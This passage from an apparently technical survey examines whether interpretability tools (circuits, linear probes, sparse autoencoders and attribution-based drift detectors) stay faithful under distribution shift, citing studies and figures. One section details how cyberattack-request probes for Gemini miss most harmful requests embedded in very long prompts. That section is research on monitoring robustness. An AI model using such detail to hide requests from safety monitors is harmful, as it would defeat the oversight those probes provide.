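Of the 30 one-layer parentheses models that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay, 18 labeled unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. The researchers suspect that the models kept the rule from early training but suppressed it on familiar strings. A description of how these models handled familiar strings could be correct about every component it named but omit the one that determined their answers to unfamiliar strings.

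Testing more prompts from the source population is of limited help. If 1,000 random prompts reveal no exceptions, the exception rate in that population is probably below 0.3%. But if all exceptions come from a kind of prompt that is 50 times as common in deployment, the rate there could be as high as 15%, by the same reasoning as the density-ratio bound for surrogates.

### Circuits on other prompts

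Tests of a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, show the difference between the two claims. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found a circuit of 26 components that seemed to identify the repeated name, suppress it and output the other one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added short sentences about Mary so that both names were repeated, which should make the circuit's apparent method fail.

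The table gives the average log odds of the right name over the wrong one. The last column is for circuits to which the researchers added some connections that the original left out.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Enlarged circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the giver's name repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

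When the prompt named the recipient three times, the full model favored the right name by odds of about 3 to 1, but the original circuit favored it by about 24 to 1. In the full model, each repeated name reaches the heads that detect repetition, so the model partly suppresses the recipient's name as well as the giver's. The original circuit did better because it included only the connections to those heads from the giver's name. The other connections had no noticeable effect in the original prompts, where the recipient appeared once.

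Nainani and colleagues found that the full model used the same 26 components for the new prompts. Adding 10 connections to the original 110 for each extra mention of the recipient made the circuit match the model much more closely. The original circuit therefore had the right components but lacked some of the connections needed for the new prompts.

A circuit can also be incomplete on ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for prompts on which the same circuit differed most from GPT-2. The difference, measured by KL divergence (which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities match), averaged 5.15 and reached a maximum of 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. If so, the circuit would describe the model less well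 on a collection of love stories.

Their test was stricter than the original one because they replaced the activations in the rest of the model with its activations on unrelated prompts, whereas the original test used prompts in which only the names had changed. Some of the divergence may therefore come from details such as the substituted place or object. Another circuit, which predicts years later than a given one, did better. Its most likely answer matched the model's even on the circuit's ten worst prompts.

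Newer studies have asked whether circuits found on different prompts really differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models tasked with copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words, then tested each circuit on the words used to find the others. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. In the next three largest models, the corresponding figures were 92 to 97% and 83 to 92%.

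Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the models did not use separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges almost as much as on that range. Circuits from rarer words transferred better, probably because they were larger. In a second task, which tested grammatical agreement, they weren't consistently larger, and circuits from more common words transferred better in four of the five models.

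A circuit found using common words may still be incomplete for rare ones, and the testing method can hide what is missing. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the chosen components, instead of only the circuit's connections, measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

Extracting a circuit with different connections is weak evidence of a different mechanism, because extracted circuits vary even when the population stays the same. In the largest model, two circuits extracted separately for the same frequency range shared about 56% of their connections, compared with 54% for circuits from different ranges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits varied more when researchers resampled the original prompts than when they paraphrased them.

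Some changes to the prompt do seem to change the computation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends analyzing each template separately. In the name task, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared templates that mention the two names in different orders. One head copied the right name in both, but the signals directing it pointed in nearly unrelated or opposite directions. A description of those signals from one template would therefore not apply to the other, although a description of the head's role would.

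Whether a circuit carries over to new inputs depends partly on its level of detail. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task in six tasks, then identified the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. These shared parts made up 88.6% of the median circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

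The larger components recurred so often partly because they were useful across tasks. With one of the two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. The claim that certain MLP blocks matter for addition will probably remain true for new addition problems, but it explains little about how the model adds. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but a list of neurons from one set of examples would omit most of the neurons that matter for the next example.

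Researchers can check a circuit on new prompts without knowing the right answers by comparing its outputs with the full model's. If the outputs differ, researchers can restore omitted connections, as Nainani and colleagues did, to find what the circuit is missing. Agreement supports the circuit only for the kinds of prompts tested.

After retraining, a known component may not do the same thing even on the same input. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training, so researchers usually don't know whether the circuit exists in another version. Accuracy on familiar inputs may not reveal a change. In the parentheses experiments, every model was almost perfect on familiar strings, but changing only the random initial weights or the order of the training data could change accuracy on unfamiliar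 ones by more than 90 percentage points.

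## Probes and sparse dictionaries on deployment inputs

Developers can read information from a network's activations without first working out its circuits. A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. A sparse dictionary splits each activation into many features, which researchers interpret afterward. Developers fit both tools to activations from a source population, so either can fail on new inputs even if the network's weights don't change.

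### How a linear probe works as a monitor

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression whose inputs are activations. Researchers run labeled texts through the model, record the hidden state x at one layer, and choose weights w and a constant b for the formula

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. Fitting makes p high for texts with the property and low for the others. To use the probe as a monitor, the developer chooses a threshold and acts on any prompt that scores above it. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

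The population affects both the probe's weights and its threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. If every prompt's score then rises by 1, the false alarm rate becomes 9%. The AUC doesn't change, because the probe still ranks the prompts in the same order.

### From short prompts to long ones

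Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens and multi-turn conversations, and chose the thresholds using short prompts. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts, made by placing a request before, after or among large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

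A probe gives each token a score, and the designs differ mainly in how they combine these scores. The table gives error rates for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same task.

| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
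| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens dilute the signal. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 1.2 in a prompt of 500 tokens but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. Attention weights only partly solve this. If each harmful token gets 50 times the weight of a harmless one, the request's share of the total weight still falls from 93% in the short prompt to 0.6% in the long one.

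Taking the maximum avoids dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The window design is a compromise that combines scores only within short passages and then takes the highest result.

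The attention and window probes differed by 1.4 percentage points in the share of short harmful prompts they missed and by 85 points for long ones, so tests on short prompts would have revealed little of the difference. Most of the loss seems to come from how the probes combine scores. An attention probe that switched to using the maximum score when in use missed none of the long harmful prompts, but it flagged 44% of the harmless ones. The prompts were artificial, so error rates on real long documents may differ.

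Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. No design was best under every shift. The moving-average probe missed 5% of harmful multi-turn conversations, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The window probe missed 26% and flagged 11%. Kramár and colleagues also combined the window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain. The combination had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide.

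### Why a refitted probe still works

Changes of subject or task cause a different problem. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. They kept the test data the same and made the probes' training data progressively less similar to it, so changes in scores could not be due to easier or harder test questions.

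The measure discards the answers that a probe rates least reliable and tracks the average quality of the rest. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly by quality and 0 if it does the same as random guessing. The table gives results for one simple type of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using hidden states from a middle layer or the top layer.

| Data used to fit the probe | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, top layer | Long answers, middle layer |
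|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The choice of layer made a modest difference on familiar data and usually a much larger one after a shift. For short answers, the probability that the model gave to its own answer was a simpler and more reliable signal, scoring 0.57 without any fitting. Of the 11 probe methods tested on Llama, only one beat it on unfamiliar data, by 0.02 under the mildest shift, and that method also used this probability. For long answers, the probability was no better than chance.

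Linear probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues fitted and tested them on each dataset separately. The activations therefore contained information about correctness, but a probe fitted on a different dataset didn't decode it correctly. Suppose correct and incorrect answers differ along one direction for trivia questions and along a perpendicular direction for summaries. A probe fitted to trivia would be useless on summaries, but a new probe fitted to summaries could separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones perfectly.

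This resembles concept shift, with activations as the inputs and correctness as the outcome. But the relation between them could also be a single curve that a linear probe approximates differently in different regions, as a linear surrogate does. The study does not distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, the developer needs labeled examples from the new population to refit the probe.

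The apparent loss also depends on how researchers grade the answers. With the automatic measure used in the table, the middle-layer probe kept 56% of its short-answer score when fitted to several datasets from a different task. When a language model graded the test answers instead, the same probe kept 71%. Stacey and colleagues also found that 54% of the earlier papers they surveyed had tested only one type of shift, which helps explain why earlier conclusions about robustness conflict.

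### Measuring activations against fixed examples

One way to make a probe less dependent on particular activation directions is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, call these examples anchors. If h(x) is the activation for input x and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the probe receives k angles instead of h(x):

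angleᵢ = arccos[h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖)]

Their main version joins the activations from all layers before computing the angles.

Anchored and standard probes were fitted to the first 128 tokens of solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict whether each solution would be correct. The AUC was 0.818 for anchored probes and 0.779 for standard ones. Without refitting, the AUC on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 0.065 lower for anchored probes (0.753) and 0.149 lower for standard ones (0.630). But the anchored probes used every layer and the standard probes used only one, so some of the advantage may come from the additional layers instead of the anchors.

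When predicting the right answer, anchored probes also did better than standard ones in every transfer between trivia datasets. Anchoring did not improve guard probes on average, which predict whether a safety model would label a reply unsafe. In transfers between two collections of prompts, anchored guard probes had an average AUC of 0.779 and standard ones 0.783.

The anchors act as a reference population, and they came from the source data, which consists of curated prompts. The target data consists of real conversations, which were farther from the anchors, and Bakker and Louizos suggest that this made transfer less reliable. Choosing anchors from the target population might help, but the probe would need refitting because its inputs would change.

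The same method can transfer a probe to a different model, since the developer can run the same anchors through both. On average, MATH probes had an AUC of 0.780 on models that were not used to choose or fit them. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original group, the AUC was only 0.524, although probes fitted to that model reached about 0.785. Trivia probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of 0.944. Successful transfer on one task is therefore weak evidence that a monitor for another task will work on a new model.

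### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

Some probes carry over without refitting. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight names, each paired with an action, followed by irrelevant text. The model had to say which action belonged to one of the names, and a probe predicted the right action from the model's hidden state. The researchers scored the answer's reliability as the probe's confidence if the probe and the model agreed, and as the negative of that confidence if they disagreed.

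The probes were fitted on one set of prompts and frozen before the vocabulary, the style of the irrelevant text or the amount of interference was changed. Under each of these three shifts, the probe-based score identified wrong answers better than the model's own confidence in all six models. The average advantage in AUC was 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136), compared with 0.120 without a shift, as calculated from the published figures. Under two combinations of shifts, the advantage stayed positive in five models, but in the sixth it was −0.081 and −0.149.

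These results are compatible with those of Stacey and colleagues, because the task stayed the same and only its surface details changed. The score also used both the probe's prediction and the model's answer. In a larger set of 16 models without a shift, the probe's confidence alone did no better than the model's confidence. The score's advantage over another simple measure, the entropy of the model's possible answers, was only 0.025, with a confidence interval that included zero.

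Even if the monitor outperforms the model's confidence, its absolute performance may also have dropped, since both can get worse together. The task was artificial, with one-word answers, so an advantage there may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether models use it by moving the hidden state toward the probe's prediction when that prediction disagreed with the model's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. This supports the claim that the probe's direction affects the output, but the researchers fitted and tested the probes on the same kind of prompt. Repeating the test on shifted prompts would show whether the claim holds for those prompts too.

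A probe can rank inputs well and still be a poor monitor. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) fitted a probe to recognize the moments before a simulated robot failed when a black rectangle blocked part of its view. The AUC was 0.972 with the rectangle and 0.689 when the camera image shifted instead. The probe still gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per ordinary episode. They fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks and starting positions, so even the AUC of 0.972 may be too optimistic for new episodes.

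### What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, fᵢ(x), most of which are zero. The decoder assigns each feature a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a learned constant and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes the average of

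‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes feature strength and so encourages the autoencoder to use few features. λ sets the balance between them.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries' training data contained only text, yet some features also responded to images. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to both descriptions and pictures of it.

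Templeton and colleagues saw this as a reason for optimism, because images differ greatly from the text used to fit the dictionary. But they called the observation very preliminary and warned against reading too much into it. They also noted that interpretability can support confidence in a model's safety only if the analysis holds on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

The bridge feature is evidence that some features carry over from text to images, but not that the dictionary captures everything important in an image. Even on text, the dictionary can leave a substantial part of the variance unexplained. Its training text also omitted conversations in Claude's format, so even ordinary use of the model differed from the data the dictionary was trained on.

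Low reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary's features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct activations from a new population well and still describe them misleadingly.

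### Correcting a dictionary for new activations

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* attributes the damage from a shift to a change in the directions along which activations are largest. A dictionary fitted to the old directions can miss part of the new activations. In the simplest case, the old activations all lie along one direction, which the dictionary captures exactly. If the new activations lie along a direction 30 degrees away, the dictionary misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of their squared length.

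The paper measures this mismatch over many directions. Let U contain the main directions of the new activations and V those of the dictionary, with each set at right angles and of unit length. The gap is

Δ = ‖UUᵀ − VVᵀ‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The extra squared length that the old directions miss, compared with the best set of the same size, lies between two multiples of Δ². A gap of zero therefore means that no other set of that size would capture more. In the 30-degree example, Δ² is 0.5 and the extra loss is half of that, or 0.25.

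The proposed correction needs about 2,000 activations from the new population but no labels. It first rotates the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new activations. It then refits the decoder to reconstruct those activations, with penalties that keep it close to the rotated version. The encoder stays the same, so each input activates the same numbered features with the same strengths as before.

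The table compares sparse autoencoders before and after correction. Comprehensiveness here is the normalized drop in the model's output score after removing the 32 most important features, and higher is better, as with text highlights. The last two columns show how much the model's prediction loss changes when reconstructions replace the original activations, so values closer to zero are better.

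| Model and new text | Comprehensiveness, before | Comprehensiveness, after | Change in loss, before | Change in loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.0089 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2, prompts that induce false statements | 1.134 | 1.303 | 0.0406 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 1.690 | 1.946 | 0.0170 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false statements | 1.425 | 1.885 | 0.0252 | 0.0163 |
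| Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that induce false statements | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

The correction improved results substantially for the two smaller models but slightly for Llama. It took less than three seconds for each smaller model and about 30 seconds for Llama. These comparisons measure the improvement on new text, but not how much the shift had harmed the results.

A further experiment weakens the claim that the gap explains the loss of faithfulness. It used a transcoder, a related dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 but raised comprehensiveness to 0.85, and doing both raised it to 0.96. The gap limits how much of an activation a dictionary can capture, but closing it is not enough to make the explanation faithful.

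The correction can also change what a feature means. In one example, GPT-2 had to predict the word "American". Before correction, the decoder directions of three selected features favored unrelated words over nationalities, with a combined score of −0.55. The score rose to +1.39 afterward, although the features' strengths and the frozen model had not changed. A researcher who corrects a dictionary should therefore recheck the names given to its features.

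### Features on misspelled, reworded and unfamiliar text

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 and its dictionaries on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When they put a typo in every word, the text activated nearly 30% more features in one layer. A score that combines reconstruction error with the activation of unusual features rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words had typos.

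Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model infers spurious concepts from misspelled text. But a dictionary fitted to clean text might need more features to approximate an unfamiliar activation, even if the model inferred no spurious concepts. Fitting another dictionary to both clean and misspelled text would help distinguish these explanations. If the extra features mostly disappeared, the old dictionary probably caused them.

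*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that rewording a request can activate a different combination of features even when its meaning stays the same. The paper tested 27 dictionaries across eight language models and found that features selected because they changed repeatedly under rewording responded again to a separate set of rewordings. An explanation that lists the features active for one wording may therefore not apply to another.

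A feature found on one dataset may not be the best one for the same concept elsewhere. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched the Gemma 2 model's dictionaries for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. On the reading questions used for the search, the best features were about 80% accurate and ordinary linear probes about 90%. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. Some of the chosen features worked well on equations but poorly on yes-or-no questions, while the linear probes did badly on questions about celebrities.

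In one layer, the dictionary contained good features for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on reading questions had not selected them, just as the original probes had missed information that the refitted probes used. Combining more features improved accuracy on the reading questions, but on other inputs it did no better than the best single feature.

Other comparisons have mostly favored ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that across eight datasets with covariate shift, plain logistic regression on activations generalized better than probes built from dictionary features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same when detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and partly as a result, their team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

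*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that classifiers built from dictionary features beat probes on hidden states in most of its tasks and transferred between languages. The method adds up each feature's activity over a text and records only whether the total exceeds a threshold. This may discard details that vary between languages, but the comparison does not establish why the method worked.

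Reconstruction error is a poor predictor of which of these uses will succeed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that one dictionary design reconstructed activations from unfamiliar images well, but the choice of design made little difference to classification. A developer who wants to use a feature as a monitor therefore needs to test it on labeled examples of each kind of input it will receive, and compare it with a linear probe fitted to the same source data.

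## Detecting a stale explanation without outcome labels

A lender may have to wait two years to learn which of this month's borrowers default. Until then, it can monitor the applicants' features, the model's predictions and the attributions for those predictions. A change in the attributions may suggest, but does not prove, that an old explanation no longer holds.

### Telling old attributions from new ones

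Mougan and colleagues treat the comparison as a classification problem. The analyst computes Shapley values for people from the source population who were not in the training data, because a model can behave differently on data it has already seen. The analyst then computes Shapley values for new inputs and marks each person's values as old or new. The analyst trains a classifier, usually a logistic regression, on half of these to tell old from new, and measures its AUC on the other half. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier detects no change. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have moved.

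The AUC also varies a little by chance. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new people in the test half, its standard error is about 0.013 when nothing has changed, so an AUC of 0.55 is clear evidence of a change. With 100,000 of each, even 0.51 is almost eight standard errors above 0.5. A difference that small may not matter, so the analyst has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

With a fixed reference population, a person's attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of predictions changes the distribution of attributions. The distribution of attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same, as in the earlier example of two features that swap ranges.

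### A change that input tests miss and one that the model ignores

Mougan and colleagues give two analytical examples with linear models. In one, the model is f = ax₁ + bx₂, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are independent in the old data and have correlation ρ in the new data. Tests on each feature separately find nothing, because neither feature's own distribution has changed. But the conditional Shapley value of the first feature changes from ax₁ to

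φ₁ = ax₁ + (ρ/2)(bx₁ − ax₂)

The analyst needs conditional values here and has to recompute them using the new correlation, because interventional values would not change.

Even with conditional values, a logistic regression detector would miss this change. In both datasets, any weighted sum of the attributions is normally distributed around 0, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the correlation. The analyst would need a more flexible classifier, such as boosted trees, or a test that responds to changes in spread.

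In the other example, the model has a third feature with a coefficient of zero, and that feature's distribution shifts. An input test raises an alarm, but the feature's interventional Shapley value is 0 for everyone, before and after the shift. Its conditional Shapley value is also 0, but only because the example assumes independent features. With correlated features, the unused feature could receive some credit, and a shift in it could set off an alarm based on conditional values. An analyst therefore can't rely on one variant to give the desired result in both examples when features are correlated.

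### Results on tabular data

To test the detector, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict x₁x₂ + x₃ and then raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂. They used path-dependent TreeSHAP, a conditional estimate. In a second test, they trained a model to predict income from US census records that excluded one ethnic group, then raised that group's share of the new data. The table shows how closely each method's result followed the size of the shift, with 1 meaning a perfect linear relationship. Its figures come from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*.

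| Method | Artificial data | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Distance between distributions of predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Test on each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Comparison of feature rankings | 0.52 | 0.81 |

On the artificial data, attributions worked far better than inputs but only slightly better than predictions. The classifier on inputs probably failed because a logistic regression cannot detect a change in correlation here, and a more flexible classifier might have succeeded. On the census data, testing each input worked as well as anything else. The clearest advantage of the attributions was that they correctly identified the features behind the shift. The detector's coefficients were clearly different from zero for x₁ and x₂ and close to zero for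 x₃.

Mougan and colleagues also trained models on Californian census records from 2014 and applied them to 2018 records from the other states and Puerto Rico. For a model that predicts employment, the detector's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico, where citizenship and military service contributed most to the change. For a model that predicts whether young adults had moved house, it was below 0.70 everywhere except Puerto Rico. Results for two other tasks are less certain because Kansas stands out for income and Puerto Rico for commuting time in the 2023 paper, but the thesis reverses the two.

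The AUC also depends on the model and the detector. For the same shift in the income data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 across combinations of seven kinds of model and six kinds of detector. Decision trees only one or two splits deep showed almost no change, presumably because they don't use most of the features. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

In 2022, Mougan and colleagues suggested that changes in attributions could reveal falling performance better than changes in inputs or predictions. In their 2023 paper, however, they acknowledged that the method cannot predict a loss of performance.

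### Whether attributions move before performance falls

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured how early a warning attributions can give. They studied frozen models that classify networks, such as groups of linked Bitcoin transactions. They expected an early warning only if the model could classify a network from either of two patterns alone. If one pattern gradually disappears, the attributions can then move to the other while the predictions stay correct.

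Their monitor scores the importance of each link and groups links by how many connections the nodes at each end have. It raises an alarm when the groups that originally mattered most lose enough importance. Grouping is necessary because nodes enter and leave the network, so node 7 may be a different account next month. When the researchers renumbered the nodes without changing the networks, their measure changed by 0.69 on artificial networks and 0.83 on Bitcoin data without grouping, but did not change with it.

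For each network, the model gave a set of labels that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. Szandala and Raczkowski counted the time steps between the alarm and a detectable fall in this coverage. A positive lead means the alarm came first. The table gives median leads from 30 runs of each change on artificial networks. The last column adds a second signal, which tracks how importance is divided among the groups.

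| Change | Lead: loss of importance | Lead: both signals |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern's links thin out | +9 | +14.5 |
| One pattern's nodes disappear | +13 | +13 |
| Nodes disappear and irrelevant links appear | +8 | +8 |
| One pattern's links reroute through new nodes | −14 | +8.5 |
| Both patterns collapse at once | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless links appear | No alarms | 1 alarm in 10 held-out runs |
| Background links increase and coverage fails | No alarms | Alarms in 29 of 30 runs |

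The sudden collapse and the harmless links were negative controls. A lead before the sudden collapse would have suggested the monitor was just a faster detector, and frequent alarms for harmless links would have meant it responded to anything new. The original signal passed both tests. The researchers added the second signal after the original one failed on rerouted links, so its success there needs confirmation on new data.

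The results also support the idea of a backup. In 18 of the 30 models, deleting the first pattern left accuracy above 96%. For these models, the median lead was 29 steps when that pattern's nodes disappeared, and the lead was positive in every run. For the other 12, the median lead was −3.5 steps.

It is less clear that the alarm measures a change in what the model relies on. When a link disappears, its importance is lost too, even if the model relies on each remaining link as much as before. When the researchers corrected for the current number of links, the alarm's lead for disappearing nodes fell from 13 steps to 6.5. They say the alarm did not respond to changes in background links because the explanation does not track this kind of change. But the signal did move as coverage fell, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The alarm missed this because it responds only to losses, and the signal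 moved in the opposite direction.

A simpler monitor, which compared the number of connections per node without using the model, gave earlier warnings. With each monitor's threshold set to avoid false alarms on harmless links, the simpler monitor's median lead across the first five changes in the table was 8 steps, compared with 3 for the monitor based on loss of importance. The simpler monitor also detected the increase in background links in every run.

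On Bitcoin data, Szandala and Raczkowski first removed the most connected nodes and later made illicit transactions resemble legitimate ones. The loss-of-importance alarm came a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, with no false alarms in 15 unchanged runs. The simpler monitor gave 32 steps of warning but raised two false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance. These leads depend partly on when the researchers introduced each change, since removing the nodes did not cause the later imitation.

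The data also include a real event, the closure of a darknet market, which none of the tested label-free monitors flagged. Overall coverage would not have revealed the problem either. With a single threshold for all transactions, the label sets included the correct label for 93.2% of transactions after the closure, but for only 8.3% of illicit ones.

### When attributions and a surrogate disagree

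Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, combine several monitors and raise an alarm if any detects a change. They compare the features that TreeSHAP ranks highest before and after a shift, and do the same with a decision tree fitted to imitate the model. They also test the inputs for drift and estimate performance from the model's confidence. The table shows some results for random forests.

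| Data and change | Model's AUC, before and after | TreeSHAP: top five features kept | Surrogate: top five features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending, noise added | 0.870, 0.870 | 5 | 2 |
| Consumer spending, 2017–2019 to 2020 | 0.859, 0.845 | 5 | 4 |
| Artificial data, noise added | 0.947, 0.846 | 5 | 4 |

In the artificial data, TreeSHAP's top five features can stay the same, even in the same order, while performance falls sharply. Zafar and colleagues recommend the surrogate, a decision tree, as a more sensitive alternative. But the surrogate changed most where performance did not change. They refitted it to the shifted data, and fitting a decision tree to a new sample can change its main features. They did not report how much surrogates fitted to different samples of unshifted data would differ.

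The unchanged TreeSHAP attributions may also have been correct, because a frozen model can keep relying on the same features after they have become less informative. Zafar and colleagues describe the added noise as covariate drift, but they kept the original outcomes. Noisy inputs predict those outcomes less well, so the relation between inputs and outcomes changed too.

In their criminal justice example, adding noise to age and race in records used to predict reoffending raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group, while TreeSHAP's main features stayed largely the same. An auditor who checked only the attributions would have missed the harm, since finding it requires outcomes for each group.

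The combined system raised an alarm in all 22 comparisons, but every comparison involved shifted data. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that more tests without harmful drift are needed to measure false alarms. Combining monitors makes false alarms more frequent when any one monitor can trigger the alarm. For example, if four independent monitors each had a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

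### Tracing a loss of performance to its source

Monitoring services from Amazon and Google treat changes in attributions as a sign that performance may have fallen. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the loss of performance and divides it among the features. The method first uses optimal transport to match old inputs to new ones so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. It then estimates the model's error by assigning each new input the known outcome of its match. Finally, it resets some of the new input's features to the match's values, recalculates the error, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in error among the features.

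The method assumes that the shift changed the inputs but not the outcomes that go with them. If the outcome probabilities for matched inputs differ by at most ε, and the error for each input lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average error is wrong by at most 2ε. The assumption fits dirt on a camera lens well, because a photograph of a 4 still shows a 4, but it does not fit the concept shift that followed the CARES Act, which changed how outcomes relate to inputs.

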